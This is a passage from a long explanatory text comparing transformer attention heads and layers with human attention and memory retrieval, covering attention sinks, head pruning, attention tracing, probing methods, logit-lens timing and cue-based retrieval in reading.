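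Neither paper tested a transformer, which has many attention heads in many layers instead of one attention layer at the end. But the suspected cause of the mismatch also applies to transformers, because after the first layer the vector at each position contains information from other positions. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes fixes that other researchers proposed after the dispute, such as sparser weights and training that guides where the weight goes. One proposal was to account for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

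### Weight and contribution

A head multiplies each token's weight by that token's value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the second contributes one of length 0.4. A display of the weights would make the first token look four times as important, although the second adds five times as much to the result.

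Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this product as a measure:

contribution of a token = attention weight × length of its transformed vector

The transformed vector is the value vector after the head's final matrix has converted it for the residual stream. They applied the measure to BERT, using the same Wikipedia paragraphs as Clark and colleagues. The separators still had large weights but contributed little. Their weights and vector lengths had a correlation of −0.69, meaning that larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the suspicion that putting weight on a separator is a way for a head to do almost nothing.

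Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words, which usually carry little information about a passage's content, by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity correlated strongly with the length of its vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06). A psychologist would count this selection of informative words as attention, yet BERT's attention weights barely reflect it.

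The measure gives the size of what a token adds to the residual stream, but later layers may not use the addition. Two contributions of size 0.4 can also cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

### Attention sinks

Language models that generate text put a great deal of attention weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found why this matters while trying to make models handle very long texts. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

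Researchers ran Llama-2-13B on a book, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens, and the model's perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. The opening words were unlikely to be so important thousands of words later, so the researchers tested replacing those four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, which showed that having some tokens at the beginning mattered much more than which tokens they were.

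Xiao and colleagues named these tokens "attention sinks" and traced them to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and the first token can receive the spare weight because every later position can attend to it. This also explains the collapse. Suppose a head gives 0.9 to the first token, 0.06 to a second and 0.04 to a third. If the first token is removed, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the head copies ten times as much from each token as it did in training.

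In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention weight, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high attention score. Its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the residual stream.

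Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attending to the first token is useful. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and over many layers and long texts the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on the first token mixes in very little. The researchers changed a single word in the input to the model Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally opens the text.

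One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B puts its attention weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the opening token the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and barely changes it otherwise.

If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common where mixing is a greater danger. In three Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average. It was 46% in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest. The researchers also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones. The second result is stronger evidence, since the Llama models differ in many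 ways besides depth. Neither result shows that the danger of mixing causes sinks to form during training.

In a related account, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the weight on the sink works as a gate on the whole head. A head that gives the sink 0.9 has only 0.1 left for everything else, so its output is weaker. Diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, seem to depend less on sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that their sinks move from round to round and that masking the main ones causes only minor losses.

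### Removing the token and removing the heads

Removing the first token and removing the heads that select it have very different effects. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which every text began with the same special token. Removing that token raised the models' average surprisal from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed opening token, an attention sink formed at whatever token came first.

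In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) left the opening token in place and switched off attention heads. They scored each head by the average weight it gave to that token. Switching off any single high-scoring head hardly changed a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Switching off low-scoring heads had more varied effects, and for some heads it lowered accuracy. The team then switched off many high-scoring heads at once and tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

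| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Accuracy held up better than under two standard methods that choose what to remove by the size of weights or activations. But perplexity on ordinary text rose in every model and nearly tripled in Llama, so the removed heads had contributed something that multiple-choice tests mostly don't measure. In Llama's early layers, removing a high-scoring head sometimes lowered accuracy as well.

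*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that handle sound and images as well as text, removing some heads with high sink scores helped performance, while removing others with similar scores harmed it. The paper concludes that the sink's value vectors can carry useful information. A large weight on the first token is a reasonable sign that a head is idle, but researchers therefore have to check by removing the head.

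### What a psychologist would have predicted

Because of attention sinks, the most heavily weighted token in a language model usually contributes very little information. Xiao and colleagues could replace it with a line break with almost no loss in performance. In Posner's experiments, attending to a place made people faster to respond to what appeared there. If attention weights worked the same way, the model would take the most information from the token with the most weight, and changing that token's content would matter.

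Unlike an attention head, a person who finds nothing relevant in one place does not have to direct a fixed amount of attention elsewhere. Gaze may be a closer counterpart to attention weights in this respect, since open eyes always point somewhere, even when the person is thinking about something else.

A second prediction concerns instructions such as "do not say X", which sometimes fail, perhaps because mentioning the word primes it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a version of this by measuring the attention weight a model gave to the forbidden word and to "do not" in the instruction as it produced its answer. On the prompts where the pull towards the word was strongest, the forbidden word received more weight than "do not". But it received about as much when the model followed the instruction (0.012) as when it failed (0.011), and the weight on "do not" was 0.006 in both cases,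 so the weights alone could not explain the failures. These figures are averages over all attention heads, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently, and they do not rule out priming through some other part of the model.

The analogy with psychological attention fits specialised heads better. The heads in BERT that link objects to verbs select a relevant word from among many, and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when its condition is met. But the attention weights of such a head don't show whether it matters to the output.

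### Tracing why a head selects a token

Researchers now test heads by intervening on them, and try to explain the weights as well as display them. Anthropic's earlier *Circuit Tracing* method traced how one feature influenced another but held the attention weights fixed. It could show that the letter "B" in a multiple-choice question influenced the answer "B", but not why a head had selected that option over the others.

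Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. They first trained a second network to break the residual stream into features. Since a head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, its score for a token then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key:

score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × how well the head matches the two)

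In an invented example, the current position has a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with strength 2, and one option has a "correct answer" feature with strength 3. If the head's match for this pair of features is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the option's score. Other things being equal, the softmax then gives that option about 20 times the weight of an option without the feature.

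Kamath and colleagues found this kind of match in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They changed only the heads' keys, weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one, and the model's answer shifted toward the wrong option. In another case, the model completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When they weakened the "opposite" features at the current position, it produced "petit" or French synonyms of it instead. Something rather like a goal, finding an opposite, helped determine which information the heads selected.

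With this method, the team also found a mechanism they had not expected. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads gave more weight to "banana" if the colour fitted, and another set did so if it did not. The team found no clear sign that the model first worked out the colour and then compared it with the statement. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded in a similar way to correct and incorrect sums.

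Interventions can also be hard to interpret. In a test of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the prediction. They suspect that when one head stops selecting a token, later heads select it instead. When they froze the weights of the heads they were not altering, they could change the prediction by altering fewer than half as many. Other heads may therefore have compensated when Sok and colleagues removed a head without loss.

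A head that plays one role in a chosen example may do other things elsewhere. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads across a wide range of text. They found that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier work had identified as part of the mechanism that measures the width of a line, also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The head that selects multiple-choice answers turned out to have a more general role, which seems to be picking out whatever content the model has marked as relevant.

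Another head gave weight to the item that did not belong in a list. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. From the country's name, the head gave more weight to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. Its weights were harder to understand in ordinary text. For example, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase.

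The head attended to "a" partly because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. The weight therefore partly reflected information stored at the position of "a" that was not part of the word's meaning. Jain and Wallace had suspected a problem of this kind in recurrent networks.

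*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to find such matches, by splitting a head's comparison of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. But explaining a single score leaves out the competition between tokens. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, and they point out that this would miss a head that selects one kind of token when it is present and another kind otherwise. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B works this way.

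## Probing studies and the difference between stored and used information

In the passage about Zambia, the vector at the word "a" contained information about a country, which neither the word nor the attention weights would have revealed. Researchers find out what a network stores at each position by training probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal vectors.

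### How a probe works

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose that a layer represents each word with only two. In this invented example, "river" is (2, 1), "teacher" is (3, 0), "eat" is (0, 2) and "sing" is (1, 3). The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's, so that nouns get positive scores and verbs get negative ones. Weights of 1 and −1 do this, giving the nouns scores of 1 and 3 and both verbs a score of −2. The researcher then tests the probe on new words. If "table" is (2.5, 0.5), it scores 2, so the probe correctly classifies it as a noun. Training a separate probe on each layer shows where the property is easiest to read.

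A high score can be misleading, because the vectors also identify the word, and a powerful probe could memorise which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so that "dog" might always be type 17 and "the" always type 3. Language models don't learn these labels in training, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

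They tested the idea on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels, % correct | Random labels, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so we can infer little about ELMo from the network's 97.3% accuracy. Comparing against random labels also changed which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have done well because it makes words easier to identify.

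*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, which rewards memorising. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers now also design controls to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles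 the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

### Which layers hold which information

An influential early result suggested that BERT works through language in the order of a textbook. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave each probe access to one layer and all the layers below it, and measured how much accuracy rose with each added layer. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

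expected layer = sum of (layer × gain) / sum of gains

For example, if layer 2 adds 10 points and layer 8 adds 5, the expected layer is (2 × 10 + 8 × 5) / 15 = 4. In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers classified "Toronto" as a place. The classification changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

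Later work showed that the average order depends partly on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the analysis with seven tasks and accounted for how many words each example spans. At any given length, BERT resolved grammatical links in lower layers than names. But if the test set contained long-distance links and short names, the links appeared to come later. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders. The order is therefore not arbitrary, but a single ranking does not establish a fixed sequence of steps.

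Newer language models show a similar broad progression with more complications. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained probes to predict 20 features, such as being edible, that people had listed for 300 objects. Bogdan used separate probes for the residual stream entering each layer, the output of the attention heads and the output of the feed-forward block. The two outputs, unlike the residual stream, show what a single layer adds.

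In the residual stream and the feed-forward output, object features were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7 of 28, then became harder to read until a slight recovery at the end. The attention output also contained the features, even though a two-word text has few relationships to work out. Relations between two things, such as whether a tractor belongs on a farm, were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, and four-word analogies in layers 10 to 15. When about 100 words of filler followed the text and Bogdan probed the last word, the information appeared in deeper layers.

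The 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B departed from this simple progression. Relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, declined, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. This pattern was clearest in the attention and feed-forward outputs. Bogdan suggests that large models may move back and forth between levels of abstraction or run several hierarchies in parallel. Probing alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

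### When the method changes the location

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested whether such locations depend on how researchers obtain a word's vector. They probed ten models, five of BERT's type and five that generate text, for 58 features that psychologists use to describe words, including frequency, emotional tone, concreteness and the time people need to recognise the word. They extracted each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its vectors over 50 sentences containing the word.

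Averaging over sentences worked best, and using the isolated word worked worst. Isolated words also gave later and more variable peaks. With either kind of context, the profile was flatter, and large parts of the network reached 80% to 90% of the best selectivity. The apparent location changes with the method because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the three methods probe different vectors for the same word. Averaging probably cancels some details of particular sentences and leaves what the word contributes to all of them.

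Tikhomirova and Wulff measured selectivity by subtracting a probe's score on shuffled ratings from its score on the real ones. The final layer was never the most selective for any feature in any model. But the location of the best layer depended on how they scored the probes. In the BERT-type models, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by raw accuracy, but only 7% were by selectivity. The order in which features peaked was more stable than the layers where they peaked. Frequency and similar properties peaked earlier than emotional tone and concreteness, and all pairs of models agreed on the order to some extent.

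Relations between words are harder to assign to a layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) probed three models for synonyms, antonyms, more general terms (such as "animal" for "dog") and more specific ones (such as "beagle"). In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three, the best probes identified 98% of antonyms, 84% of specific terms, 75% of general terms and 74% of synonyms. The information was spread widely around the middle layers, and the best layer varied too much to single one out.

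Diera and Scherp then used a second network to break Llama's vectors into 32,768 sparse features, only a few of which are active at once, and picked the 256 that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding the antonym features to unrelated word pairs raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from real antonyms changed the probe's classification in 62% of cases. Changing random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. For general terms, adding features also had a large effect (69 points), but removing them changed only 35% of classifications, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Diera and Scherp measured only the effect on the probe and did not test whether these changes would alter what Llama writes.

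### Removing information to see if the model uses it

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this. Control tasks do not solve the problem, because they test only whether the probe reads the information or memorises the labels. Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

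In the invented example, the probe relied on the difference between the two numbers. Removing the direction that carries this difference replaces both numbers with their average, so the nouns "river" and "teacher" become (1.5, 1.5), "eat" becomes (1, 1) and "sing" becomes (2, 2). The nouns now lie between the two verbs, so no linear probe can separate nouns from verbs. The removal also erases any other information that depended on the difference, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

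When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94% of the time. Removing information about broad parts of speech from the last layer lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could detect a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it affected BERT's accuracy, though six is a small number for a correlation.

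Phrase boundaries may still have been useful earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from individual layers, predictions suffered most around layers 5 to 7 of 12. They also found reason to doubt the textbook order, based on Tenney and colleagues' finding that parts of speech become readable earliest. With the word visible, removing parts of speech did the most harm in layer 11.

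The method can also remove too much information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the tests. For grammatical relations, the original method made 779 removals from vectors of 768 numbers. Mean projection instead removes only one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average vector and the average of the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

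| Property removed | Original method, % | Random equivalent, % | Mean projection, % | Random equivalent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than random removal, so those results are not evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection caused smaller losses, but its random equivalent caused almost none, so its results are much better evidence of use. LEACE, another precise method, gave similar results. All these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, so a property that seems unimportant may remain in a form the probe can't detect. Researchers can also test whether a model uses information by adding a direction instead of removing one, as in the Golden Gate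 Bridge experiment.

### Registering a stimulus and attending to it

Psychologists distinguish between registering a stimulus and attending to it. Many of the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without reporting it. The phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are similar in one respect, since the information was there but did not help produce the answer.

The comparison stops there, because people can use information without trying to attend to it. In Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiments, people responded faster when two words were related, although the task did not require them to consider the relation. Removal tests also measure average effects over many sentences, so they can show that BERT relies on parts of speech in general, but not what it selects at a particular moment. To test for something like selective attention, researchers would have to keep the input the same, change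 the task, and check whether removing the same information now had a different effect.

### Depth as a stand-in for time

A transformer has no reaction time, but its layers run in order, so questions that make people hesitate may also be ones that a network resolves only in its later layers. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this idea in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

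Suppose a four-layer model's probability for the correct answer, measured after each layer, is 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on one question and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on another. Both end at 0.9, but the first set sums to 2.5 and has its largest jump between layers 1 and 2, while the second sums to 1.3 and has its largest jump between layers 3 and 4. Hu and colleagues calculated such sums and jumps for the model's uncertainty, its confidence in the correct answer, and its preference for that answer over a tempting wrong one. They also measured how strongly each layer boosted the correct answer over the tempting one.

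They compared these measures with human performance on five tasks. People typed the capitals of 42 countries and US states from memory, or chose between the capital and a better-known city, such as Springfield and Chicago for Illinois. In the other three tasks, people sorted animals into categories by moving a mouse, judged whether arguments were logically valid, and identified objects in distorted images. The text tasks used three sizes of Llama-2, and the image task used vision transformers.

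Hu and colleagues first predicted each human measure from the model's final output alone, then added one layer-by-layer measure. The table shows some of the largest improvements for the smallest Llama-2 model. A larger F value means stronger evidence that the added measure improved the predictions.

| Task | Human measure | Layer measure added | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Accuracy | Rank of the correct answer, summed over layers | 43.5 |
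| Recalling capitals | Number of backspaces | Layer that most boosts the correct answer | 21.5 |
| Choosing capitals | Accuracy | Layer where the correct answer gains most on its rival | 25.3 |
| Choosing capitals | Reaction time | Layer that most boosts the correct answer | 13.0 |

These improvements remained significant after correction for the 1,010 comparisons in the paper, although F does not measure how much more accurate the predictions became. For the animal task, the layer measures helped most in predicting reaction times and when the computer mouse accelerated fastest. In the capital-recall task, the middle layers tended to favour the better-known city, and later layers then boosted the correct one. The animal task showed less of this competition.

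The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* presented these results as "similar ways of thinking". The paper concludes more cautiously that similar properties of a question may make it easier or harder for both people and transformers. One such property could be how often a city is mentioned. Chicago is prominent both in people's memories and in training text, which could delay the correct answer for both people and models even if they reach it through different steps. The comparison controlled for the model's final output but not directly for the familiarity of the cities.

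More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and others, described by Hu and colleagues. Predictions from early layers corresponded better to fast measures, such as how long people look at a word, and predictions from later layers corresponded better to the N400, a slower brain response. This supports a rough match between the order of layers and the order of human responses, but it does not show how many milliseconds a layer corresponds to.

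### Stages of inference

If depth works like time, the order of the layers should matter. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy without retraining. The main exception was the first layer, where changes ruined the predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

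From these and other experiments, they proposed that language models go through four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines tokens into words and names | Early heads give more weight to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards an answer |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
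| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The second stage makes it harder to tell from the logit lens when a model's answer is determined. A layer may contain information about the answer before that information is in a form the final output step can read, so an answer that appears late in the logit lens may have been determined earlier.

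Lad and colleagues suspect that models tolerate these changes because the residual stream lets information bypass any one layer, so that many shorter paths contribute to the prediction. Two neighbouring middle layers may therefore work more in parallel than in sequence. This makes it hard to treat each layer as one step in time, although a rough order from early to late stages can still hold. Lad and colleagues also caution that the stages overlap and describe averages, and that a model may process particular kinds of token differently.

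## Attention as memory retrieval in reading and recall

A transformer's layers are at best a rough stand-in for the time people need to process a word. According to one psycholinguistic theory, people spend some of that time retrieving earlier words from memory. They often need an earlier word to make sense of the current one, and they can attend to only a few things at once. Several researchers have argued that an attention head resembles this retrieval, which would make "memory" a better label for it than "attention".

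### Cue-based retrieval

In the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table," a reader who reaches "are" has to find its subject. Van Dyke and Lewis proposed in 2003 that readers do this by cue-based retrieval, and Lewis and Vasishth built a computational model of it in 2005. On this theory, the verb supplies cues, here "subject" and "plural". The reader compares them with everything in working memory at once and retrieves the best match. "Key" matches the first cue and "cabinets" matches the second, so the reader may retrieve the wrong noun. Psycholinguists call this similarity-based interference.

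People read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", although both contain the same error. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, adopt the explanation that readers who retrieve "key" notice that it does not agree with the verb and take time to reconsider the sentence, while readers who retrieve "cabinets" miss the error and carry on. Wagers, Lau and Phillips argue from seven experiments that the confusion arises when readers look up the subject again at the verb, not because they stored "key" as a plural.

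Each part of this theory has a counterpart in an attention head.

| Cue-based retrieval | Attention head | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cues from the current word | Query | "are" needs a plural subject |
| Features of a stored item | Key | "cabinets" is plural but not the subject |
| Content of that item | Value | Information about "cabinets" |
| Degree of match | Dot product | "cabinets" matches one cue of two |

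Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for "subject" and one for "plural", and the query at "are" is (2, 1.5). If the word "key" has the key vector (1, 0) and "cabinets" has (0, 1), their scores are 2 and 1.5. If we ignore the other words and the scaling, the softmax gives "key" a weight of 0.62 and "cabinets" 0.38. With the singular "cabinet", whose key vector is (0, 0), the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so making the distracting noun plural reduces the subject's weight.

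Even in this simple case, the attention head always copies a mixture of the two nouns, whereas the theory holds that a reader retrieves only one, and sometimes the wrong one.

*Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) treats an older idea in psychology, Tulving and Thomson's encoding specificity principle, as a common foundation for cue-based retrieval and key-value memories. According to this principle, retrieval succeeds to the extent that the cues overlap with the features a person stored when memorising. A language model has a similar constraint, because it computes a token's key when it processes that token, and all later queries have to match that same key.

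### Interference in GPT-2 and in reading times

Ryu and Lewis (2021) were the first to test this comparison in detail, in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, using GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. In ungrammatical sentences, the verb had lower surprisal when a distracting noun matched it in number, which correctly predicts that people read the verb faster. The same was true of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

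They also examined heads that specialise in grammatical relations. They measured how widely a head spreads its weight by its entropy:

entropy = −sum of (weight × log₂ weight)

In the invented example, entropy rises from 0.53 bits with "cabinet" to 0.96 bits with "cabinets". Ryu and Lewis found that attention in GPT-2 also became more diffuse when a similar noun was present. Researchers had to choose features such as "plural" by hand for earlier models of cue-based retrieval, whereas GPT-2 learned its cues by predicting the next word.

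But entropy alone can't predict whether people will read faster or slower. In grammatical sentences, interference slows people down. Van Dyke found in 2002 that people read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". In the slower version, "warehouse" is also a subject, so it competes with "resident". Attention should be more diffuse both in this slow case and in the fast case with "cabinets".

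In ordinary text, where most sentences are grammatical, people read more slowly where a model's attention is more diffuse, as expected. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, using about 725,000 reading times from 180 people who read ten stories one word at a time. They measured how diffuse attention was by its entropy, adjusted for the number of preceding words. Following Kobayashi and colleagues, they accounted for the length of each token's vector as well as its attention weight. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, people took 1.8 milliseconds longer to read a word, against an average of 335. This small effect remained after the researchers accounted for surprisal, word length and word frequency.

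They also tested Transformer Grammar, a variant that replaces each completed phrase with a single vector, so that later words retrieve phrases as well as words. Its entropy improved the predictions almost three times as much, and using both models worked better than either alone. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people store both sentence structure and sequences of words. Transformer Grammar had the advantage of being given the correct structure of each sentence, but the results were similar when another model worked out the structures word by word.

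GPT-2 predicts interference effects less well when they depend on predictability. In *Transformer language models partly predict retrieval interference effects*, Tung and Brennan (2022) recorded brain activity while people processed Mandarin sentences that leave out a noun mentioned earlier. The effect of interference on one brain response, the P600, depended on how predictable the missing noun was, but GPT-2's surprisal did not show this dependence.

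### A model with one retrieval per word

Timkey and Linzen saw a problem with using GPT-2 as a model of human memory. Its smallest version has 144 attention heads, so if each head performs a retrieval, the model performs 144 for every word. In Lewis and Vasishth's theory, people perform only one or two. Different heads can also give different results. In Timkey and Linzen's tests, one GPT-2 head was sensitive to distractors that matched the verb in number but not to those that matched it in meaning, and another head showed the opposite pattern.

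Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head. At each word, the head retrieves information once from all the earlier words, and the network uses the result to predict the next word. The head cannot attend to the current word, since a person would not need to retrieve a word that is already in mind. They trained 15 versions on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, and ten of these also learned to predict grammatical categories.

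The test sentences came from an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg. People memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence, and judged whether the verb could continue it. "The drawer with the handle really cuts" makes no sense, because drawers don't cut. "The drawer with the knife really cuts" makes no more sense, but people accepted it more often. To compare the network with these judgements, Timkey and Linzen calculated

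relative attention = weight on the subject / (weight on the subject + weight on the other noun)

The lower this figure, the more often a person should retrieve the wrong noun and overlook the problem.

Relative attention fell when the other noun matched the verb in number, and also when it matched in meaning. When the subject was wrong in both respects, the two effects added up, as they did in people. So a single head that had learned only from text reproduced both kinds of interference, though their sizes matched less well. People correctly rejected 75% to 90% of the sentences in which the other noun did not match the verb, but relative attention in those sentences was only 0.53 to 0.56, barely more than an even split between the nouns. Meaning also had a weaker effect than number on relative attention, while the two effects were equally strong in people. The effect of meaning was not weaker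 in surprisal from the same network, so interference in meaning may have more to do with violated expectations than with retrieval.

### Testing memory limits on reading times

If memory limits shape how people read, adding similar limits to a transformer should make its surprisal a better predictor of reading times. Three earlier studies found such an improvement, all by favouring recent words. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) limited a model's context to a few preceding words, De Varda and Marelli (2024) made attention decay exponentially with distance, and Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) subtracted a penalty proportional to distance. None of these methods depends on what the intervening words are, although cue-based retrieval predicts that their identity matters.

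*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of limit in one experiment. In the table, s is the usual scaled dot product between the query at the current position i and the key at an earlier position j.

| Attention variant | Weight on token j | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | softmax(s) | No added limit |
| ALiBi | softmax(s − m × (i − j)) | Distance |
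| N-gram | softmax(s) if i − j < N, otherwise 0 | Distance, with a cutoff |
| Forgetting Transformer | softmax(s + log fⱼ₊₁ + … + log fᵢ) | Content of the later tokens |
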